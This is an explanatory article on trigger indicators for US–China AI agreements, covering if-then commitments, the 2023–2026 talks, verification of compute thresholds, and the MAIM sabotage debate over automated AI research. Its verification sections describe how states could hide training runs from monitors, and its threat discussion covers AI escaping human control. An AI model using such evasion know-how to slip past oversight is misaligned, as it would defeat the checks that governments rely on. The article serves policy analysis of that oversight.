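# Trigger indicators for AI agreements between rival states: what both sides can observe and verify

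## What a trigger indicator is, and where US–China talks stand

A trigger indicator is a measured quantity or event that, by prior agreement, brings a stronger obligation into force. In an agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), rival states, chiefly the United States and China, would accept light duties now and promise heavier ones that take effect when a chosen measurement passes a set value.

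Suppose two countries share a river and agree that when the gauge at the border reads five metres, the upstream country will halve the flow from its dam. The water level is the indicator, five metres is the threshold at which the agreed response begins, and halving the flow is the response. Below five metres, the upstream country only has to send its neighbour a daily reading. "Escalation" here means moving from daily readings to a reduced flow, not using military force. The two governments can sign without forecasting the weather, but both have to trust the gauge.

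### From flood planning to AI

Much of the current idea of a trigger indicator comes from water management. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot et al., 2013) presents a plan for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, where changes in climate and society over the coming decades were uncertain. Under such a plan, a government takes a few actions immediately, prepares others, and monitors conditions. A signpost is the information it tracks, and a trigger is the signpost value at which a prepared action starts.

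AI policy arrived at a similar structure about ten years later. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop it in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment under the name "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. In his example, the capability is giving advice that would give a malicious user a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

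Nobody can test for the capability by having novices build real weapons, so developers use easier substitutes. Karnofsky suggests that the commitment should take effect when the capability is near, before it has clearly arrived, a margin he calls a "buffer". He also sees a political advantage in the conditional form, because people who expect the danger soon can sign the same text as people who never expect it. The sceptics expect to pay for little beyond the testing. By 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published voluntary frameworks along these lines.

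Late that year the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit organisation, proposed applying the same structure to states. Under its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the signatories, including the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Their public AI safety institutes would set this threshold. A developer could continue if it showed a regulator that its model's risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002% a year, the figure the proposal gives for nuclear reactors. It is unclear how anyone would calculate such a percentage for an AI model. The proposal offers little on verification, the hard part of an agreement between rivals, beyond the remark that signatories would have an interest in checking on one another.

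### The terms and the five candidates

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of the trained model, for instance to answer a question or write software.

Training and inference both consist of huge amounts of simple arithmetic. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would carry out about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP if they ran continuously for 100 days. People write training compute in powers of ten because the totals are this large.

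A developer can publish a model's weights, or keep them secret and sell access to the model. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* explains that anyone can download, inspect and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. Chinese developers have increasingly published their weights, while many of the most advanced American models remain closed. The difference matters for an agreement because a rival can test an open-weight model on its own machines without asking permission.

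Five kinds of measurement could serve as the trigger indicator:

- Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer uses to train a model.
- A chip stock is the number of advanced AI chips that a state or company holds, weighted by their performance.
- Capability evaluation results are scores on tests of what a system can do, such as a cyberattack exercise or a set of long software tasks.
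- Incident reports are notices that an AI system has done harm or slipped its limits, for example by breaking into a computer network.
- Economic signals are the traces that AI leaves in figures such as investment, company revenue and employment.

Each has to be visible to an adversary without intrusive access, to move early, and to leave little room for dispute.

### Why rivals find it harder than companies do

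Inside a company, one management owns the model, runs the tests and pays for the response. It may want to interpret a worrying score favorably, but its engineers can examine the same data, as can any regulator with the power to request it. Rival governments have no shared data. Each must either trust test results from the other's laboratories or rely on national technical means, its own satellites and intelligence services.

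Each also has reasons to distort what it reports. In the river example, the upstream country sells electricity from its dam and gains from a low reading, while the downstream country gains from a high one. The incentives are more varied with AI. A state that has crossed a threshold gains by hiding the fact if it can go on working while its rival stops. A trailing state gains by playing down its own progress, and by exaggerating the leader's if the response would hold the leader back. The Los Angeles Times described a pattern in earlier bargaining over trade and cybersecurity in which Beijing pleads that it is behind and wins concessions that Washington later regrets.

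No statement from Beijing could settle American doubts about China's AI plans. Beijing says it is concentrating on applying AI across its economy and is not racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to perform any intellectual task that a person can. Most insiders accept this, according to the same newspaper. But Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, voiced a question that others in the field also ask: is it "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere?"

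Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large research institute with ties to the Ministry of State Security, described the Chinese version of the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma in *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*. The louder the calls to slow down, the faster everyone goes, because no side will pause alone and risk losing the initiative in computing, military AI or industrial standards. A trigger that bound both sides at once would address that fear if each could tell whether the other had stopped.

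### The talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News, summarises it as a discussion of technological risks and global governance. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation came with high hopes, but that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and the conversation soon turned to US export controls. An analysis published by China-US Focus also acknowledges that the dialogue tends to stall on technology restrictions and sanctions.

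In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was harder to agree on than it sounds. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) points out that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies and that Chinese officials are wary of any American proposal for reducing risk. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

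Interest returned in the spring of 2026 with Mythos, an Anthropic model that many in American industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Alarm in both capitals led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, where he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left out chip export controls. They met during a round of trade consultations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

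Days later, at their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and claimed that both leaders had adopted the wording, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese media kept using "artificial intelligence". By 17 November, nobody had publicly said what would trigger an alert through the channel or who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

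Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year. A fourth was expected in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. According to the Chinese account relayed in UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, Xi spoke of closer coordination against AI safety risks and of keeping AI under human control. Trump said the next day that the two had agreed to "joint guardrails". China's short record of the meeting does little to clarify that remark, as jacquesthibs (2026) observed in *Trump on superintelligence*.

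Bessent reported one firmer point, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Shenzhen understanding does not include a quantity or event that both sides can check, which a trigger needs.

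UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue. Bessent had said on 10 November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It was still unclear then whether the round would produce an agreed threshold of any kind.

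### Traps, reluctance and Liu Chong's proposal

Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". Chinese scholars say much the same in public. Before the September summit, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University warned that Washington might use AI dialogue as another way to delay China's progress (World Journal, *中學者：美想藉AI對話 拖延中國發展*). He also thought the two countries should consider drawing up rules. When American AI executives called for slower development that month, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed the appeal as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance.

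The suspicion has a real basis, because the same threshold can look like a trap to either side, depending on the agreed response. Suppose that response is a freeze on training above some level of compute, and American companies reach that level first. If the freeze then binds everyone, China must stay below the level American companies have already reached. If it binds only the side that crossed, American companies cannot go further while China catches up.

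Chinese views of the danger from AI have changed since Geneva. In September the minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI, but Beijing would not slow development, according to Rao (2026), *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, carried a warning that AI could come to threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, some readers take this as the journal's own view, and the article does not call for slowing development.

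The United States objects to binding rules of any kind. Trump said in Shenzhen that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His administration relies on voluntary commitments and existing agency powers at home, while Beijing supervises its companies centrally, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. This matters for any trigger with a serious response, because a president who cannot readily order an American company to stop a training run is poorly placed to promise Beijing that it will stop. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Precedent is a little more encouraging for modest schemes. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident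 Dialogue* cites the two militaries' regular consultations on safety at sea as evidence that such talks can last when the meetings are routine and the scope is narrow.

The Chinese proposal closest to a triggered commitment came from Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at CICIR, within days of the Washington summit. Choi's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* summarises it, drawing on the South China Morning Post. Liu argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous, so the two countries should give up on abstract red lines and build a system that adjusts the level of response as the risk changes. In his view, they need not share core technology or model parameters, or adopt the same industrial policy, but they first need a common vocabulary. It should settle how much autonomous behaviour counts as dangerous, which actions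 by a model amount to a security incident, and at what point rising risk should lead developers to slow or stop training.

With several response levels instead of one red line, the early steps can be small, perhaps only an exchange of information, so a disputed reading does little harm while the two sides learn whether they can trust each other's figures. But the word "adjusts" is ambiguous. If the response rises automatically when an agreed measurement passes an agreed value, Liu's system is a series of triggers. If officials must first agree that the risk has grown, they will have to negotiate each step, probably at a bad moment. Liu's questions leave open which measurement would decide. Views also differ within his institute, where Li wants the two countries to draw clear red lines around high-risk behaviour.

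Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing information about AI risks, because so many of their most advanced models are closed. This would put the first burden of proof on the United States, which is ahead in AI.

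## Three tests: visibility, lead time and resistance to dispute

A trigger indicator has to pass three tests that conflict with one another, because the things easiest to see from outside, such as buildings and power lines, are usually only indirectly related to the danger.

### Visibility

Visibility is how closely a rival can estimate an indicator's value using access it can count on. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) sorted ten ways of checking an AI agreement by the access each one needs, assuming that the state being checked is trying to hide something.

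- National technical means need no consent. Satellites can pick out the cooling units and waste heat of a large data centre. An intelligence service can also study electricity use, customs records and large payments for chips, or listen to insiders.
- Access-dependent methods need the other state's permission. Inspectors visit data centres, chip factories or AI developers, count equipment and read records.
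- Hardware-dependent methods need rules for chip makers. The chips themselves would report their location, or send an alert when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose. Chips already in circulation lack these functions.

An indicator scores best when states can read it by national technical means alone, because the other side's consent to inspections is least reliable near a threshold. A state close to crossing one can block readings by delaying the inspectors' visas or declaring a building a military site. The agreement could count a refusal as a crossing, but then every visa dispute would become a dispute about AI. States can also evade national technical means by building underground, pumping waste heat into a lake, or putting a data centre inside a power station, where its electricity use would be hard to pick out.

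Checking a trigger is also harder than searching for a forbidden site, because the observer has to estimate a quantity. Wasil and colleagues think that accurately measuring the electricity a data centre receives would allow a reasonable estimate of its computing, though perhaps one that catches only large violations. Suppose the threshold is 10^27 FLOP and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way. An estimate of 8 × 10^26 could then mean a true total anywhere from 4 × 10^26, which is below the threshold, to 1.6 × 10^27, which is above it. An indicator is visible enough only if the error is small compared with the gap between ordinary activity and the threshold.

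Seeing an object does not help much if its permitted and forbidden versions look alike. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined how the characteristics of twenty-four technologies that states have used to arm themselves affected attempts at arms control. They point to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, and it determines how much inspectors would learn that has nothing to do with the agreement.

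Limits on long-range missiles became easier to agree once the United States and the Soviet Union could tell missiles apart from space rockets. In 1964 they tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites with extensive support buildings. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed limits on their missiles in the SALT talks.

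Biotechnology never separated in this way. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, in a plant that may be full of unrelated trade secrets. To learn anything, an inspector has to look closely enough to expose those secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". Of the five technologies they place in it, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems.

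They also expect AI to fall into the dead zone. An inspector would need to look inside a system to learn its purpose, and states will refuse because they will use similar systems in so many places. They suggest that rivals might do better to agree on behaviour, whose effects others can see, than on what each may possess. But a state can then respond only after the damage is done.

This verdict concerns AI systems and their uses, but a trigger can avoid part of the problem by ignoring use. If the threshold covers every training run above a certain size, an inspector only has to tell training from other computing and measure the amount, whatever the model is for. Daley places large computing clusters somewhere between the silo and the fermenter. They need thousands of chips, a lot of power and elaborate cooling, so others can find them. But one cluster may serve both a commercial product and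 an intelligence agency, and records of its activity could show a rival how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He studied three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, for AI that depends on thousands of specialised chips, preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed. The preparation is considerable, and governments had yet to do it. They would need secure, affordable ways of checking hardware without exposing secrets, and a partial verification system that they could extend quickly once they had the political will.

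### Lead time

Lead time is the time between an indicator crossing its threshold and the danger it warns of. The parties cannot use all of it. Some passes before the rival notices the crossing, some while the governments agree that it has happened, and some while the response takes effect. The remainder is the usable margin:

usable margin = lead time − (detection time + agreement time + response time)

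In a hypothetical case, the trigger is a data centre growing beyond a certain size, and the danger follows 18 months later. The rival needs four months to spot and measure the site, the governments need three to accept the measurement, and the response, a new inspection system, takes six to set up. The usable margin is 18 − (4 + 3 + 6) = 5 months.

In the other, the trigger is a model's score on a test of hacking skill, and the danger follows only three months later. The rival learns the score after one month and agreement takes two, but the response still takes six. The usable margin is 3 − (1 + 2 + 6) = −6 months, so the inspections start six months after the danger arrives.

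Better monitoring alone could not make the hacking trigger work, because the response takes too long. Even if the rival learned the score the same day and both sides accepted it at once, the margin would be 3 − 6 = −3 months. If developers had prepared a pause that they could carry out in one month, and the agreement required it without further talks, the margin would be 3 − (1 + 0 + 1) = 1 month. It therefore matters whether the response in Liu's system would be automatic, since an indicator that moves late leaves no time for talks.

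Detection time also depends on when the evidence appears. Wasil and colleagues want "early and reliable" warning signs, where early means before a state gains any meaningful advantage from its violation. Daley makes the same point about training runs. If monitors discover a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

Nobody knows the lead time exactly, and an average can mislead. Suppose the danger in the data-centre case could follow at any point between 8 and 28 months after the crossing. The average is still 18 months, but the time left in the worst case is 8 − 13 = −5 months. Cautious negotiators would put the shortest plausible lead time into the formula. They could then gain time by lowering the threshold, but more harmless projects would cross it and cause false alarms.

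### Resistance to dispute

A threshold crossing achieves little if the state that has to act can plausibly deny that it happened. Disputes take four forms, and different evidence settles each one.

- A dispute over the fact is about whether something happened. One government reports a huge training run, and the other insists that the building stood idle. Inspection or reliable records could settle this.
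- A dispute over the measurement method arises when both sides accept that the run took place but count it differently, for instance because only one of them includes failed trial runs. They can prevent this by writing the counting rules in advance.
- A dispute over the meaning arises when both accept the number but disagree about what it shows. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service.
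- A dispute over the attribution is about who is responsible. A developer could spread a training run over several companies or countries, so that no single one crosses the threshold.

Technical disagreements between rivals easily become political. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept, not expert calculations. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the category that required inspections.

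Opponents of a full ban could also point to a real way of cheating, because an explosion in a large enough underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal. Nobody knew how well this would work in practice, but opponents could assume the conditions most favourable to a cheat and argue that any remaining possibility of cheating made a treaty unacceptable. Daley expects similar arguments over a compute threshold. Some objections will be about genuine defects, and others will be attempts to kill the agreement.

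A state can also have honest grounds for doubting an alarm. Suppose that the danger is present in 5% of the periods that an indicator covers. The indicator fires in 90% of those periods, but also in 10% of the periods when nothing is wrong. Out of 1,000 periods, 50 contain the danger and set off 45 alarms, while the other 950 set off 95 false ones. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are right, or about 32%:

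(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32

A state that faced an expensive obligation could truthfully answer that the alarm was probably false. The absence of an alarm would be much more informative, since only 5 of the 860 periods without one would contain the danger. If the false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 1%, about 83% of alarms would be correct. But lowering the rate usually means requiring stronger evidence, which makes the indicator fire later and miss more real cases.

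The starting figure of 5% is open to argument. With the same indicator, a government that first put the probability of danger at 30% should raise it to about 79% after an alarm, while one that started at 1% should raise it to only about 8%. Washington and Beijing could therefore accept the same reading and the same error rates and still reasonably disagree about whether to act. This strengthens the case for attaching only light obligations to a single alarm and reserving heavier ones for when several indicators point the same way.

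### The dispute over sabotage

A trigger is hardest to use when the response is an attack. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, rivals would sabotage the project. They would act covertly at first and then, if necessary, with open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to discourage the attempt.

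MAIM can begin without a treaty, but it needs a red line, an event at which a state would act. Hendrycks's example was thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. He and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion" because each generation of AI would develop the next. He wrote that it would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes and disputes his example.

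Arnold's article raises four problems for anyone who tries to watch for such a line. One is that compute, chips and data centres may be poor proxies for progress, since satellite pictures do not show better algorithms. By his account, the Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models had required, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. Another is speed, since a breakthrough could arrive before a rival's intelligence service understood what it was seeing.

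Arnold also expects decentralised development, with at least a dozen American laboratories, some spread over many sites, and several more in Europe. The last problem is that a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the technology too. Each side will therefore tighten its secrecy and may spread false reports that it is behind.

He argues that with so little information, a state could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. It might even attack early because it feared its rival was about to attack.

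MIRI has more specific objections to the red line. By the time a state has deployed AI systems that can do all AI research, almost no lead time is left. A permitted use, such as writing software autonomously, is also close to a weapon that could disable a rival's nuclear arsenal. And the line is hard to define, because developers hand over their research to AI gradually and no single step looks large enough to justify an attack. Strategists call the tactic of advancing in such small steps "salami slicing". Even developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they can improve it substantially after training. A foreign government would know even less.

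MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, both of which outsiders could monitor more easily. The institute acknowledges that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, because the aim would be to prevent advanced development altogether, not just to police its last stage. Someone who wants development to continue could therefore agree that these earlier stages are easier to monitor and still reject MIRI's line.

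*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replied to Arnold and other critics in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Hendrycks and Khoja argued that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also rejected the claim, which they attribute to David Abecassis, that a recursion might take only days or weeks. They wrote that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

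The usable margin depends heavily on that estimate. A saboteur does not need the rival's consent, so agreement time is zero. If the recursion takes six months, detection three and sabotage one, the margin is 6 − (3 + 0 + 1) = 2 months. If the recursion takes only three weeks, it finishes before the saboteur detects it. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so both sides are arguing from forecasts. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that the line might be too close to superintelligence, and say that greater transparency would then let states commit to earlier lines.

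Some argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Laws also work with loose words such as "reasonable". The argument may well be right about deterrence, where a vague line can make a cautious rival keep its distance. But vagueness is much less helpful in an agreement, because a state that has to pause its own training will naturally read a vague threshold in its own favour.

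MIRI's earlier line does better on visibility and lead time, but Arnold's point about proxies applies to it. A country with fewer chips and better algorithms could become dangerous without crossing it, and another could cross it just by building an ordinary cloud service. Crossing the red line at automated research would be a better sign of danger, but a rival might learn of it too late or never be sure it had happened.

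Transparency would help with either line, but MIRI sees a circularity in how MAIM would get it: states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, yet they need the inspections to know when the threat applies. An agreement avoids this problem if both governments choose to open up. Daley thinks this is plausible only while neither expects a small, temporary lead to become permanent, since otherwise the leader would give up its advantage by letting its rival watch. But the case for MAIM starts from the fear that a lead could become permanent. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would push reluctant states towards openness.

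## Training compute

Laws in the European Union and California already use training compute as a trigger for regulating companies. A developer takes on extra duties once the training of a model passes a set number of operations. Training compute is easy to define, and a developer can calculate it before the model exists, but a foreign government would find it much harder to determine.

### How to calculate it

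The usual formula multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Chips run below peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the same as Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 10^26 / (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 30% utilisation, it would take nearly 39 days.

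The European Commission (2025) describes this formula in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, those that can do many different tasks, but leaves developers free to choose any method that is accurate enough. The guidelines also give a second formula, which needs no information about chips and works as an approximation for some language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

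A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

### Thresholds in law and in MIRI's draft

The thresholds that governments have adopted, and the ones MIRI has proposed, cover a range of 10,000 to one.

| Training compute above | Where | What follows |
|---|---|---|
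| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's draft | Training needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| 10^23 FLOP | EU | The model normally counts as general-purpose, and its developer must document it |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI's draft | Ban on further training of an existing model |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft | Ban on training |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU | The EU presumes "systemic risk" and adds safety duties |
| 10^26 FLOP | California; Illinois from 2027 | Transparency and safety duties, most of them for large companies only |

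Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to be highly capable. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against hackers. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

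In the United States, Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. California then put the same threshold into state law. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Most of the law's duties apply only to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Illinois has adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

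MIRI's proposal is far stricter because it is meant to prevent superintelligence altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to report a run before starting it and give an international technical body its code and supervised access to its data. On-site inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing. This threshold is a trigger in the full sense because crossing it brings inspection into force. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be banned.

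The draft describes its numbers as guesses. It sets the ceiling slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a model released in December 2024, to leave a buffer for better algorithms. By mid-2025, at least 50 models were above it. Many of these have public weights that nobody can recall, so the draft has a separate, lower limit on training them further.

### What a rival can see from outside

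Satellite images and power readings can give a rough upper limit on how much training a data centre could have done. In the example above, the site could not have exceeded 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation. But it might have completed one run of 10^26 FLOP, ten runs of 10^25 FLOP, or no training at all while its chips were used to answer customers' questions. Only the single large run would cross a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the building would look the same in all three cases.

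Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought it would be difficult to tell these cases apart from power readings if a state was trying to hide something, though access to some of the code would help. They also warned that a developer could spread one run over several modest sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could match the 100,000-chip run if the developer had overcome the slower connections between them. An observer who judged each site separately could miss the run.

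Estimates are much better when developers publish the inputs. DeepSeek's unusually open technical report on V3 states that the model has 671 billion parameters, uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, in line with the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give. The match mostly shows that the arithmetic is easy once DeepSeek has supplied the numbers.

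The chip formula requires more guesswork. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 for the arithmetic used in training. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 10^25 FLOP. Training took about 3.3 × 10^24, so they must have averaged about a third of their peak speed. An analyst who knew the chip-hours but assumed 50% utilisation would have estimated 5 × 10^24, about 50% too high. A foreign intelligence service would normally have to estimate the chip-hours as well.

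Few developers are this open about their most advanced models, and disclosures for models released in 2026 are scarce. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission has to protect their trade secrets, so its officials may know figures that analysts in Beijing have to guess.

Commentators with no reason to deceive one another still disagree about which models have crossed a compute threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* said that no current model met California's threshold and that it was several orders of magnitude above them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counted a handful of models above the same threshold. Crowell & Moring wrote later, and some models may have crossed in between, but that cannot explain the whole disagreement, because DeepSeek-V3 was already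 within a factor of about 30 of the threshold in 2024.

### Why the threshold drifts

The same number of training operations produces a more capable model each year, as developers find better designs, better data and more efficient training methods. Ho and colleagues, in a 2024 study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of five to fourteen months. That is a reduction by a factor of roughly 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Scher and colleagues round the factor to three.

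The spread matters over the life of an agreement. If a model needs 10^26 FLOP to train today, a developer could match it in two years with about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the central rate, 3 × 10^25 at the slow end of the range, or 3.6 × 10^24 at the fast end. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, negotiators would have to cut it by a factor of between 3 and 28 by then.

Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues credited a single invention, the transformer design behind most current language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction in training compute, or about two years of ordinary progress. Their estimated rate of progress is based on how well models predicted text up to 2023, and it is unclear whether the same rate applies to newer methods.

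Those newer methods also weaken the link between training compute and capability. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the developer adjusts its weights to favour successful attempts. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is the same kind of work as serving customers, so an outside observer would struggle to separate the two. A model can also give better answers by using more computing on each question, which adds nothing to its training total. And a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) and gain much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the computing.

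GPT-5 is the best-known case of a newer model trained with less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, having put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. OpenAI has not published either figure. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more. A trigger set just above GPT-4.5's training compute would not have fired for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is more capable.

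The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, so more and more models cross any fixed threshold. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A government worried about the burden on its companies would therefore want to raise the threshold, while one worried about danger would want to lower it as algorithms improve.

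The EU is already debating whether to change its compute threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to spare local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also favoured revising it and letting developers rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10^25 in September.

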